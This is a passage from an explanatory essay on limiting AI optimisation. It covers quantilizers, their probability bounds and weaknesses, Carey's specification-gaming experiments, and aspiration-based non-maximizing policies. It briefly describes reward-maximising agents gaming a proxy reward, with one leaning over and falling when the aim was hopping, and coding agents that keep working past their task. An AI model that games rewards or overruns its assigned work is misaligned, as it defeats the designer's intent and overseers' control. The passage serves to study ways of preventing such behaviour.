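A satisficer may pick any acceptable option, including a dangerous one. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restricts the choice further (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The designer specifies a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by likelihood. The agent ranks these actions by expected value and picks at random from the best fraction $q$, with probability proportional to their original weights.

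If a person would choose action $a$ with probability $B(a)$, the quantilizer chooses it with probability

$$Q(a) \le \frac{B(a)}{q}$$

Suppose people would take some disastrous action once in 10,000 times. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% of people's actions would take it at most once in 1,000 times, even if its faulty goal ranks the disaster first. A maximiser with the same goal would take it every time. By the same reasoning, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of the people whose actions it chooses from.

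Armstrong's objection seems to apply here as well, because the agent could build a maximiser to do the job. MIRI replies that building one may be a good way to meet a threshold but is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. The quantilizer will hardly ever build a maximiser if people hardly ever would. Similarly, if people rarely keep working for an hour after finishing a task, a quantilizer based on their behaviour would rarely do so. A base distribution drawn from the behaviour of coding agents that overrun would not offer this protection.

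Repeated choices are a more serious weakness. If each of ten actions can become ten times as likely, a harmful plan made up of all ten can become up to ten billion times as likely. One answer is to choose among complete plans or ways of behaving rather than single actions. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested this in three games that each rewarded something only roughly like what the designer wanted. One game rewarded leaning forward when the aim was to hop forward, and an agent trained to maximise the reward leaned over and fell.

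The quantilizers did better on the real aim than the maximisers in all three games. In the hopping game, one quantilizer also clearly did better than simple imitation of the people who had demonstrated the game, but in the other two games quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey also shows that the guarantee is useful only when the stated reward can overestimate an action's true value by any amount but underestimate it only by a limited amount.

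It is also unclear how to train a quantilizer. A comment in a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation, calls this an open problem. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a simple approximation for language models, in which a program samples several answers from a model imitating a good person and returns the best one. With one sample, the result is only as capable as a random good person. More samples raise its ability but weaken the protection, because taking ten samples, for example, can make a given answer up to ten times as likely.

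### Aiming for a range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single value to maximise with an aspiration, which is a user-specified range of acceptable average results on several measures. One example is to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. A user could also include the number of steps as a measure, which would limit the average amount of work.

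At each step, the agent calculates which results it can still achieve and chooses actions that keep the average within its aspiration. Suppose it should collect ten units on average. Action A is its first choice, but the lowest average it can achieve after A is 12. After action B, the highest is 4. It can choose A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25, which gives 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10. It then updates its aspiration to match the action it took.

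The example also shows a drawback, since the agent never aims for ten in a single run. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that make the total vary less. Many actions usually satisfy an aspiration, so the agent can also prefer those that stay close to ordinary behaviour or avoid situations where a later fault could cause chaos. They advise against maximising even these safety measures and recommend keeping some randomness in the choice of action.

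The main practical objection is that the method needs an accurate model of what every action can lead to, which nobody has for a task such as repairing a large codebase. Dima and colleagues reply that reinforcement learning could estimate the necessary values, and report promising early experiments with a single measure. Their guarantee would then depend on how well the agent had learned. In Metoyer's puzzles, learning failed even though solving the task was the best behaviour under the reward.
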